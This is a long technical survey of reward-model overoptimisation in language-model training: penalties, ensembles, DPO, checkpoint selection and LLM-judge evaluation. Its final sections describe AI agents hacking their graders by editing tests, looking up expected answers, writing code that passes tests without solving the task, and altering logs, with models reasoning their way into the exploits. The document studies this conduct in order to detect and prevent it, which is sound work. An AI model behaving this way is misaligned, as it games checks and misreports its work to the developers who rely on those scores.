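The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K) / σ, where it equals σ√(2K). For best-of-64, this limit is 2.5 standard deviations. The best of 64 normal draws is on average 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, so the limit is fairly tight.

A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M different responses, of which 2pM on average suit the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. At most, a developer can get the best of roughly 2pM normal draws, which has an expected value of at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

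Once K exceeds log(pM), a larger KL budget no longer raises the limit. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify increasing the budget by about log 10, or 2.3 nats. For best-of-n, that means about ten times as many samples. The unknown p cancels out, so this rule can be used to adjust a budget that already works, but not to choose a starting budget. The 2.3 nats is also the upper end of the range. Aouad and colleagues prove that some set of comparisons and some proxy come close to the limit, but in that construction the data term is log(p√(2M)), which grows by only 1.15 nats when M grows tenfold. The benefit is modest either way. With p = 1, going from 100,000 to a million comparisons raises the limit on the gain by less than 10%.

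The bound levels off, whereas the curves in the 2022 experiment fall. The theoretical proxy scores each response at its expected gold reward given the data, so a response that nobody compared gets an average score and optimisation does not favour it. Real reward models sometimes give unfamiliar responses very high scores, so a developer who exceeds the budget can end up well below the limit.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, applied best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 samples on new prompts, and recorded the highest gold reward reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) had an R-squared of 0.992 (1 is a perfect fit), compared with 0.571 for growth in proportion to M. R-squared for the curve stayed at about 0.95 or above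 when they added enough noise to flip a third of the labels.

For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as √(log M), with an R-squared of 0.990, and the difference was not statistically significant. The two curves have nearly the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, so ten data points can hardly distinguish them. With the larger proxies and noise-free labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better. These fits are for the height of the peak, so the rule about the budget still rests mainly on the theory.

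The study only selected or reweighted responses that the original model had already written. It did not train a policy or test human preferences. Reinforcement learning can lead a model to write responses it would almost never have written before, and reward models are least reliable on those responses.

### What a KL penalty does

One way to keep to a budget is to penalise the reward by λ times the KL divergence. The ideal policy under this penalty multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(reward / λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. One extra point of reward makes a response 7.4 times as likely relative to the others when λ = 0.5, and 22,000 times as likely when λ = 0.1.

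In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. Runs with different penalties settled at different KL divergences, but at any given KL divergence, the penalty left the gold reward unchanged and raised the proxy score, widening the gap between them. Lambert, by contrast, writes that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be sensitive to training settings, so the question remains open.

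The penalty strongly discourages outputs the original model would almost never write. When Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that a reward model scored too highly, the best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence from the original model and raise the average reward by about 0.02. The penalty is much weaker against bad behaviour the original model already shows. If that model cheats on one task in 1,000, making it cheat every time adds only 6.9 nats.

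### Why heavy tails defeat the penalty

Heavy-tailed errors can make plain selection useless, and Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty doesn't solve the problem. If the proxy's scores have a heavy tail under the original model, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. Their proof works by raising the probability of scores above a threshold t to c/t for some constant c. This adds at least about c to the average score, however high the threshold, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows.

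Suppose the original model's responses score above t with probability 1/t². Scores above 100 then have a probability of 0.01% and average 200. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises the average score by about 2 points, with a KL divergence from the original model of 0.036 nats. Producing scores above 10,000 just 0.01% of the time also adds about 2 points, with a divergence of only 0.0008 nats. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a 2-point gain would require a divergence of at least 2 nats. In the heavy-tailed case, users get the original model's responses almost every time and an overrated one occasionally, so the proxy score rises substantially while the target hardly changes.

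The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case the target might still improve. They also proved that weakening the penalty raises the target without limit if the target and the error are independent and light-tailed and the target has no upper limit.

Capping the reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure but can also remove important information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with capped rewards, which would have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming enormous. A cap also doesn't stop ordinary cheating, since a model can cheat to earn a pass-or-fail reward, which is already capped.

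### A stronger penalty for unusual outputs

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends a different penalty. It defines reward hacking less strictly than the definition based on ranking every pair of policies. Under its definition, a proxy only has to correlate with the true reward on the original model's behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the original model's.

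Their penalty uses the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities, while χ² divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. A response that has become 1,000 times as likely counts as 6.9 in the KL average and 999 in the χ² average. The χ² divergence is about 1 for both heavy-tailed policies above, so achieving the gain through more extreme scores no longer reduces the penalty.

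If r is the correlation between proxy and true reward, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1 / r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

with each gain measured in standard deviations under the original model. The guarantee requires scores with a finite variance, which the heaviest tails lack (including a 1/t² tail that never ends).

The bound can be calculated for best-of-n, whose χ² divergence on a single prompt is (n − 1)² / (2n − 1), or 1.3 for best-of-4 and 31 for best-of-64. If the proxy scores are normally distributed, best-of-4 raises the average proxy score by 1.03 standard deviations and best-of-64 raises it by 2.34. The bound then guarantees that best-of-4 improves the true reward if r is above 0.42, but best-of-64 only if r is above 0.91. Below those values, the true reward may still rise, but this isn't guaranteed. A developer could estimate r by having people carefully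 score a sample of the original model's outputs.

The researchers tested the penalties on a language model, with a larger reward model as the true reward and five training runs per method:

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | 9.16 ± 0.80 |
| Proxy, KL penalty | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty | 16.94 ± 0.07 |

Training without a penalty was disastrous, but the choice between penalties made little difference. The χ² penalty's lead of 0.13 is smaller than the spread among the KL runs. The table also reports each penalty at the strength that gave the best true reward, an advantage a developer wouldn't have.

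For agents that take many steps, what the penalty applies to may matter more than which divergence it uses. In a simulation of insulin dosing, giving a slightly lower dose each time kept each decision close to the original policy's but led to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising changes in individual doses never produced a better policy than the original, while penalising changes in the overall distribution of glucose levels and doses greatly improved the true reward with either divergence. The two penalties are the same when a chatbot writes one response. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition of a correlated proxy.

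### Pessimistic selection

The χ² divergence can also make best-of-n safer. Choosing the highest-scoring response favours those the reward model overrates most. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-n eventually gets worse as n grows, and designed a replacement, InferenceTimePessimism, that doesn't. It samples many responses and accepts or rejects each at random, with probabilities chosen so that the result approximates the best policy under a χ² penalty.

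Under a χ² penalty, a response's probability grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cut-off, and responses below the cut-off are never used. If the cut-off is 1 and two equally common responses score 2 and 11, the second becomes ten times as likely as the first. A KL penalty with λ = 1 would make it about 8,100 times as likely, and best-of-n would choose it over the first every time both appeared. The χ² penalty therefore limits the harm if the score of 11 is a mistake.

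On the GSM8K maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while the accuracy of the pessimistic method rose without falling back. The pessimistic method's main advantage is that the developer no longer has to find the right n. The developer still has to choose a penalty strength, and best-of-n with a well-chosen n sometimes performs as well.

No selection method can fully make up for a poor reward model. Huang and colleagues proved that for any method there are cases where the loss, compared with an ideal policy, is at least

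¼ × √(C × error²)

The error is the reward model's typical error on the original model's responses, and C measures how rarely the original model writes what the ideal policy would. The result requires C to be at least 16. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the typical error is 0.1, the loss can be at least 0.1 when the ideal response appears once in 16 samples, and at least 0.5 when it appears once in 400. Making good responses more common, for example with supervised fine-tuning, can therefore help as much as improving the reward model.

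### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble of reward models gives a developer another reason for caution, because the models may disagree about a response that one of them overrates. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways to combine their scores. Suppose they score two responses like this:

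| | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Response B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | 2.4 | 1 | −1.5 |

The mean prefers B because of a single high score, while the two cautious rules prefer A.

Coste and colleagues followed the gold-reward design of the 2022 experiment but also mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between annotators. With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 responses, neither cautious rule led to overoptimisation, but using the mean did when the labels were noisy. The final gold reward was about 75% higher with an ensemble than with a single reward model under noisy labels, and about 30% higher under clean ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which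 removed much of the gain.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. They trained some ensembles of reward models from a single pretrained model and others from five separately pretrained models. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n sampling with one reward model beat the original model's summaries 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretrained model and 90% with an ensemble from separately pretrained models.

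Even the more varied ensembles shared some errors. When the researchers trained a chatbot for helpfulness, the share of answers containing lists rose to roughly 50%, although only about 8% of the responses in the preference data had them. Summaries doubled in length under one reward. Under another, for factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers, much like the fine-tuned models that gained precision by saying less. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to act on. A KL penalty wouldn't have helped much with the lists either. If the original model used them in 8% of answers, raising that to 50% would add only 0.6 nats of KL divergence.

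The studies probably reached different results because their labels contained different kinds of error. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, and random mistakes tend to affect each reward model differently. Human annotators have consistent tastes, such as a mild preference for longer summaries, and every model trained on their choices can exaggerate the same taste.

Researchers have since looked for ensembles that need less computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several, including separate scoring layers on one shared model and a single model made by averaging the parameters of several. But Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that members with more in common will also make more of the same errors.

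### Refreshing the reward model

Instead of guarding against a fixed reward model's errors, a developer can collect new comparisons on the current model's outputs and train a new reward model. Annotators then see whatever tricks the model has picked up and can mark them down. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If the developer covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gold reward becomes

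d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

This is β × d × log k more than a single round would give. At the distance where a single round would peak, two rounds would give 69% more gain and four would give 139% more.

These figures are probably too optimistic. They assume that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The fitted curve is also infinitely steep at d = 0, so the formula makes short rounds look better than they can be. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail below some minimum distance. They did not run the experiment. New reward models also would not fix errors that the annotators make every time.

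Aouad and colleagues' bound doesn't show how much refreshing helps, because it covers only the case where the developer chooses all the comparisons before learning anything about the rewards. Comparisons aimed at the current model's best-scoring outputs could help more than the same number chosen in advance.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO overoptimises too, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They varied β, the constant in the DPO loss that controls how far the model moves, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

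Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With looser KL constraints, the largest models performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately. IPO overoptimised less. Its loss penalises the gap between the chosen and rejected responses for being too large as well as too small. Correcting for length did not eliminate overoptimisation, so the models were exploiting more than a preference for long summaries.

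The reinforcement learning curve from the 2022 experiment fitted these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve. The results are therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall as d increases than they are for either formula.

Rafailov and colleagues explain the failure with a prompt that has three possible responses. The data contain two comparisons, one preferring the first response to the second and the other the reverse. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the model treats these two responses equally. Splitting all the probability between them achieves that, but so does giving nearly all of it to the third response, which nobody has judged. Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so there are many such solutions. In a small simulation, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in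 the data.

Some researchers have tried to fix this by changing the loss. Huang and colleagues describe χPO, an earlier method that adds a χ² penalty to this kind of training. But Laidlaw and colleagues note that the work behind χPO is mainly theoretical.

A developer has to judge new outputs to find the point at which further DPO training makes the model worse, and should begin well before the end of the first pass through the data. The usual training statistics don't show this point. For models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs was clearly related to the win rate. A falling probability for the chosen responses isn't a reliable sign either, because it accompanied improvement at first and decline only later.

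## Watching a run and choosing the checkpoint

The last checkpoint of a training run usually scores best on the proxy, but an earlier one may serve users better. To find it, the developer has to measure something other than the proxy during the run and decide beforehand how to use the results.

### A procedure

1. Before training, choose one trusted measure for ranking checkpoints and a few guardrails, which are measures that must stay above a fixed floor. The hospital might rank by F2 and set floors for recall and for the share of records that get a readable list.
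2. Divide the labelled data kept out of training into a selection set and a reporting set.
3. Test the starting model with the same prompts, sampling settings, length limit and answer-reading code that the checkpoints will get.
4. At regular intervals, log the trusted measure and the guardrails beside the proxy, along with each term of the reward, response length, answer rate and KL divergence.
5. Stop if a guardrail is below its floor at two tests in a row, or if the trusted measure has not reached a new high for an agreed number of steps.
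6. Among the checkpoints that meet every floor, take the one that scores best on the selection set. If others are within a standard error of it, take the earliest, since too little optimisation usually costs less than too much.
7. Test that checkpoint and the starting model once on the reporting set, and publish those scores.

The measure has to be chosen before training because different measures can favour different models, and anyone who chooses it after seeing the results can also choose the winner. Verma compared four ways of keeping a run stable. One led on validation accuracy at step 40 but came fourth on the highest training reward reached within 100 steps.

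Requiring two bad tests in a row makes false alarms much less likely. If a healthy run has a 5% chance of failing each test, and the tests are independent, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one of 20 but only about a 5% chance of failing two in a row.

The stopping rule also needs to allow for lag in the training curve. Verma found that training curves trailed the model's real ability by roughly 50 to 100 steps, so ten flat steps are weak evidence that the model has stopped improving. That range comes from one developer's runs, but others can estimate their own lag by finding the shift that best aligns the training curve with the held-out curve. Waiting uses computing time but does no lasting harm, because the earlier checkpoints are still on disk, so a developer can be less strict about when to stop a run than about which checkpoint to select.

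### Two statistics for divergence

Sahoo and Shenk logged two rewards for every response their legal model wrote in training. The proxy reward drove the updates, while the true reward was +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. They calculated two statistics from these rewards.

The rolling correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two rewards over the latest W responses:

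rolling correlation = corr(proxy reward, true reward) over the last W responses

With W = 128, each value covers about four training steps. Sahoo and Shenk expect a value near 1 from a healthy reward and a drift towards zero or below from a bad one. Their run ended at −0.020, which is indistinguishable from zero because the correlation between two unrelated quantities has a standard error of about 0.09 with 128 responses. They don't read it as a negative relationship.

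The correlation was close to zero throughout the run, so it gave no warning of a change. It showed that the proxy had little to do with correctness, which the developers could have learned from a few hundred of the starting model's responses. If a model answers almost nothing, or gets almost everything right, the true reward barely varies and the correlation becomes unstable or undefined. The correlation also doesn't depend on the averages, so two rewards can stay well correlated within each window while one average rises and the other falls.

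The regret gap does compare averages:

regret gap = (rise in average proxy reward) − α × (rise in average true reward)

α converts the true reward into the proxy's units. It is the slope of the proxy reward against the true reward during the first 10% of training, when the two supposedly move together. If α is 2, a rise of 1 in the proxy and 0.5 in the true reward gives a gap of zero. The legal run ended with a gap of 1.097, or about 1.1 units of proxy reward without a matching gain in correctness.

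Accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell during that first 10% of the run, from 50.0% at step 15 to 44.0% at step 30 and 33.3% at step 45, while the proxy rose. If the proxy rises as the true reward falls, α is negative, and a later fall in the true reward then *reduces* the gap. With α = −2, a fall of 0.3 would reduce it by 0.6. The final value of the gap is also noisy. The smoothed proxy rose by about 2.2 over the run and the true reward hardly changed, which should give a gap of about 2, and the curve did reach that level at times.

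Computing either statistic requires the right answer to every training question, and a developer who has those answers would normally put correctness in the reward. Plotting accuracy and answer rate on a fixed set of held-out questions is simpler and would have revealed the collapse sooner. A monitor should also not depend on the same features as the proxy. Sahoo and Shenk's third diagnostic, a score for how lawyerly a response looks, depended almost entirely on length, which the reward was also raising, so the score rose to 0.98 out of 1 and stopped being informative.

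### How many questions a test needs

The size of the test affects how confident we can be that the search agent's fall in accuracy from 26.8% to 19.9% was real. A score p on n questions has a standard error of √[p(1 − p)/n]. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

| Questions per checkpoint | Standard error of the difference | Size of the fall |
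|---|---|---|
| 36 | 9.9 points | 0.7 standard errors |
| 216 | 4.1 points | 1.7 standard errors |
| 500 | 2.7 points | 2.6 standard errors |

With 36 questions, two equally good checkpoints would differ by at least this much about half the time. With 500, they would about 1% of the time. The middle row shows 216 questions, the total for six benchmarks with 36 questions each, because the agent's scores were averages over several benchmarks. A developer needs about 590 questions per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size at the usual 5% significance level, and roughly four times as many to detect a fall half as large.

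With 500 questions, a 5-point gap between two checkpoints could still be luck, because the margin of error for the difference between two independent scores near 50% is ±6.2 points. Verma recommends 500 questions for choosing checkpoints because a margin of ±4.4 points is small enough to detect a 5-point gap, but that margin applies to a single score.

Testing both checkpoints on the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because only the questions on which they disagree add noise. If they disagree on a share d of n questions, the standard error of the difference in their scores is √[(d − difference²)/n]. With 500 questions and 15% disagreement, a 5-point gap is 2.9 standard errors, up from 1.6 with separate sets of questions.

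Verma learned from the agent's results how much test size matters. The best checkpoint, at step 750, scored 66.7% on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and 41.7% on Natural Questions, with about 36 questions from each. On 500 questions from each, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%. Some neighbouring checkpoints also changed rank, but the best one stayed first. On 36 questions, the drops equal about four fewer right answers on TriviaQA and two or three fewer on Natural Questions. Drops of that size aren't surprising for a checkpoint that stood out because it had scored well.

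A larger test doesn't help if the test itself changes. The two unreconciled results for that version, 30.8% and 23.1%, both came from tests with 500 questions per benchmark, so sampling error probably doesn't explain the gap. Verma suspects differences in the question files, the description of the search tool, the code that reads the answers, the saved checkpoint or the search index. In another of Verma's tests, a trained 14-billion-parameter model scored 16.7 points above its baseline when it answered directly, but 23.6 points below it when both could reason first.

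More questions also can't show that one *training method* beats another, because the same method gives different results with different random seeds. Verma measured a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. The number of runs needed for each method is then about

runs = 7.84 × 2 × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²

which comes to 16 runs for a 5-point difference and about 98 for a 2-point one. (The 7.84 corresponds to the same 80% chance and 5% level.) Someone who only wants the best checkpoint from a run that already exists can ignore this.

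### The best of twenty equal checkpoints

Suppose a run has 20 equally good checkpoints, and their test scores have independent, normally distributed errors. The chance that all 20 errors are below z standard errors is Φ(z)^20, where Φ(z) is the chance that a single error is. This chance is 50% at z = 1.82, so the highest error has a median of 1.82 standard errors, and its mean is 1.87. The checkpoint with the highest score therefore looks, on average, nearly two standard errors better than it is.

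If 20 checkpoints all have a true score of 27% and their measurement errors are independent, the highest measured score will exceed 27% by about 1.9 standard errors on average. That is 3.7 points on a 500-question test and 14 points on a 36-question test, where the developer would expect a best score of about 41%. Testing every checkpoint on the same questions reduces this inflation, because the checkpoints then share part of the error, and the shared part doesn't favour any of them. If half the variance is shared, the inflation is 1.3 standard errors.

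Choosing the checkpoint with the best score does no harm here, since all 20 are equally good, but reporting that winning score is a mistake. The checkpoint's score on the reporting set has a new error that played no part in its selection, so the new score is right on average. The reporting set stops working this way if a developer dislikes the result and goes back to pick another checkpoint, because it has then become a second selection set.

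### A held-out measure that misses the damage

A large, precise, held-out test can still fail to detect the damage done by training. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) fine-tuned three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on 9,600 questions and answers about new facts, taken from either engineering documents or biomedical articles. It then tested each of the six resulting models on five general benchmarks.

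| Benchmark | Average change in accuracy | Median words before | Median words after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | −44.9 points | 190 | 20 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | −36.0 points | 122 | 54 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | −30.5 points | 46 | 23 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | −28.0 points | 242 | 42 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | −0.4 points | – | – |

Scores on the four benchmarks that require a written answer fell by 35 points on average. MMLU scores changed by no more than 2.8 points in any of the six models, because Shi and colleagues scored it by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. This method required no writing, so it could not detect that the model had stopped writing properly. Asked for a letter in lowercase urging a friend to vote, one fine-tuned model replied only "Please go and vote in the upcoming election."

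The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, and the models had learned to be that brief everywhere. Some of the loss is due to format. On BIG-Bench Hard, the scoring program could extract no answer from 45% of responses, up from 6%. These failures still matter to a user who needs the answer in that format.

Response length would have been a warning sign that was easy to monitor. Shi and colleagues measured it on three benchmarks for 60 models fine-tuned in various ways, and the rank correlation between change in length and change in accuracy was 0.77 to 0.84. Length isn't enough by itself, though, because one of their variants still lost 4.3 points in mathematics when its answers stayed at the original length.

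Their remedy is to have the original model answer 9,600 general instructions once, then penalise KL divergence from it on those answers during fine-tuning. This cut the average decline over all five benchmarks from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models learned the new facts about as well as without it. Applying the same penalty to the answers about the new facts instead barely helped, and IFEval still fell by 43 points. When monitoring a run, a KL divergence measured only on training prompts may therefore be a poor guide to how the model has changed elsewhere. The study covers only small models and short runs.

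### An LLM judge as the trusted measure

For open-ended answers, the trusted measure is often an LLM judge, and often the same one that supplies the reward. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the main check on a run was the training judge's score on held-out questions. This score can reveal overfitting to the training questions, but not whether the model is exploiting the judge. The paper acknowledges that it has no comparison with people or other judges.

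Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference a separate judge makes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science questions, each with a rubric listing the criteria for a good answer. The two training judges were GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly inaccurate, and GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate. Every 25 steps, a panel of three stronger models from different companies graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

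With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward rose until the end or very near it, while the panel's score peaked midway. The training reward therefore never gave a reason to stop. The researchers also looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous test, and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
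|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Some of these credits are noise, since a judge may grade two similar answers differently. The share would therefore be above zero even without exploitation, so its rise is more informative than its level. GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria on the untrained model's answers, so checking a judge before training can badly understate the errors it will make later. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

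The discount is often smaller. In *How2Everything* (2026), Qwen3-4B gained 13.2 points under its training judge and 9.2 under each of two outside judges. Another model's gain was slightly larger under one outside judge than under the training judge. In *Autorubric* (2026), the average score rose by 0.039 with the training judge and 0.023 with another, though the second judge also graded fresh responses. Scores from different judges aren't on the same scale, so modest gaps like these don't prove exploitation, though a gap that widens during the run is better evidence of it.

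Ideally, the second judge comes from a different model family than the one used in training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reserves GPT-OSS-120B for evaluation but trains some of its models against GPT-OSS-20B, which is from the same family and may make some of the same errors.

Changing the judge but keeping the rubric can still miss problems that the rubric doesn't cover. When the panel graded the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B against the rubrics, it preferred that model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. They rated the trained model's answers more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for including something, and little of it penalised errors or padding. The judges without rubrics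 might be too hard on long answers, and only human readers could settle which verdict is right, but using both kinds of judge at least shows a developer that they disagree.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a stopping signal that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the model's own prompt, sampled ten answers and calculated

gap = average per token of (log probability without the rubric − log probability with it)

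The closer this gap is to zero, the more closely the model's writing without the rubric matches its writing with it. In all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. Two of those runs improved until near the end, so only the two with GPT-4o-mini really tested the signal, and neither was repeated.

### Judges that pass failed work

Judges of agents often pass a failed attempt that reads well, such as one that includes a polished confirmation of a booking that never went through. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* by basing the rubric on real outcomes. A program repeatedly revised the rubric's text so that judgments better matched the outcomes of customer-service attempts, which were known from the final state of a database. A 7-billion-parameter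 model then used the finished rubric to judge new attempts without access to the database.

The rate of false passes fell from 17.3% with a generic rubric to 11.5% with the new one. That is a reduction of a third, although the paper calls it roughly half. It comes from three attempts, and all three differences favoured the new rubric, but if the two were equally good, all three would favour the same rubric a quarter of the time. On shopping tasks, the new rubric ranked attempts somewhat better, but its scores were slightly further from the true ones. The idea is sensible and easy to try wherever some outcomes are known, but this experiment is too small to show that it works.

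### How much human checking is enough

Let R and A again be the shares of right and wrong answers, respectively, that a judge accepts. If the model's true accuracy is θ, the judge reports on average

judged score = θ × R + (1 − θ) × A

and solving for θ gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend:

θ = (judged score − A) / (R − A)

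With R = 0.9 and A = 0.3, a true accuracy of 50% appears as 60%, and a true accuracy of 40% appears as 54%. The judge's scores are therefore too high for a weak model, and they fall by only 6 points when true accuracy falls by 10.

R and A have to come from outputs that people have also graded. Lee and colleagues estimate that about 200 are enough for a 95% interval less than 10 points wide, but in their example the corrected accuracy is zero, so the interval can extend only upwards. At a true accuracy of 50%, the requirements for a margin of ±5 points are quite different:

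| Method | Outputs that people must grade |
|---|---|
| Human grades alone, no judge | 384 |
| Lee and colleagues' correction | about 640 |
| Human grades adjusted by the judge (PPI++) | about 240 |

For this judge, then, the correction needs more human work than doing without the judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares the correction with PPI++, which starts from the average human grade and adds a multiple of the difference between the judge's average on all outputs and its average on the human-graded ones. The correction has one advantage: it stays valid if the human-graded outputs come from an easier or harder set, provided R and A are the same there.

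R and A may well change during training. Suppose a model learns to write wrong answers that the judge accepts, so that A rises from 0.3 to 0.5 while true accuracy falls from 50% to 45%. The judged score rises from 60% to 68%. Correcting it with the old A gives 63%, so the 5-point fall in accuracy looks like a 13-point rise, compared with an 8-point rise without the correction. Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in real data. On biology questions, one judge's R − A was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's, and applying a single correction to two models could give a confident result with the wrong sign.

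People therefore have to grade a random sample of outputs from each checkpoint in the comparison, without knowing which checkpoint produced them. In the example above, grading 240 outputs per checkpoint would give a margin of error of about ±7 points on the difference. Grading that many is practical for the starting model and one or two finalists, but not for 20 checkpoints, so a second judge has to do the routine monitoring.

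A smaller check against human ratings can still reveal a poor judge. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three people rated 150 responses, and the judge's ratings matched theirs almost as closely as theirs matched one another's (0.786 against 0.807, where 1 is perfect agreement). The judge rated some kinds of response as less harmful than people did, so the paper uses its scores to track changes in harmfulness during training rather than absolute levels, which still assumes that this underrating stays constant.

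Agreement on a varied sample may also overstate how well a judge can tell neighbouring checkpoints apart, because their answers are often nearly equal in quality. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges were much less consistent when the answers were close, and that human graders were also inconsistent on complex tasks.

### From symptom to next check

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
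|---|---|---|
| Proxy rises, trusted measure falls | Overoptimisation or reward hacking | Plot each reward term separately; read the outputs whose proxy scores rose most |
| Precision rises, output shrinks | The model withholds uncertain items or answers | Recall and answer rate; the old model with a stricter cut-off |
| Response lengths cluster at the limit | The limit cuts off answers | Repeat the test with a higher limit |
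| Reward is flat and most GRPO groups have identical rewards | No training signal | Change the difficulty of the questions or the reward |
| Reward is flat but groups still vary | Slow learning or a lagging curve | Wait for the agreed number of steps, then test on held-out questions |
| Training judge's score rises, second judge's does not | The model exploits the training judge | Have people grade the newly credited criteria |
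| Judges with a rubric prefer the new model, judges without one prefer the old | The rubric omits something | Blind human comparison; look for padding and false claims |
| Multiple-choice scores hold, written answers get shorter | Fine-tuning has changed how the model responds | Benchmarks that require written answers |
| One checkpoint stands far above its neighbours | Luck | Retest it on new questions |
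| The same checkpoint gets two different scores | The test has changed, or it is small | Compare prompts, settings and answer-reading code, then the number of questions |

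## Testing whether the model has learned to exploit its grader

The legal model gained reward by writing longer responses, but it had no access to the code that counted its words. An agent that can run programs and edit files may be able to access its grader. It can change the tests, look up the expected answers, or write a program that passes the tests without solving the task. A metric that has drifted still measures something about the work, but a score from a compromised grader may not. Grading more outputs or reweighting the reward doesn't help when the grader is compromised.

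*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward hacking into four levels. At the first, the model uses padding and flattery to exploit surface features of good answers. At the second, it makes up reasoning to exploit graders that check only the result. At the third, it exploits a judge's weaknesses. At the fourth, it alters the tests, logs or tools that people rely on to see what it did.

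In 2016, OpenAI described an early case in which an agent rewarded for points in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, counts it among the exploits that simple algorithms found more or less by accident.

Current agents often reason about an exploit before using it. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale for 72% of the hacks, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

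### Tasks with no honest solution

Hacks are hard to count because a hack that passes the tests gets the same score as a real solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks that nobody can pass honestly. It takes short programming problems from LiveCodeBench and bugs in real software projects from SWE-bench, then uses a language model to alter the tests so that they contradict the written description. The prompt told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong. Any pass is therefore a hack, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

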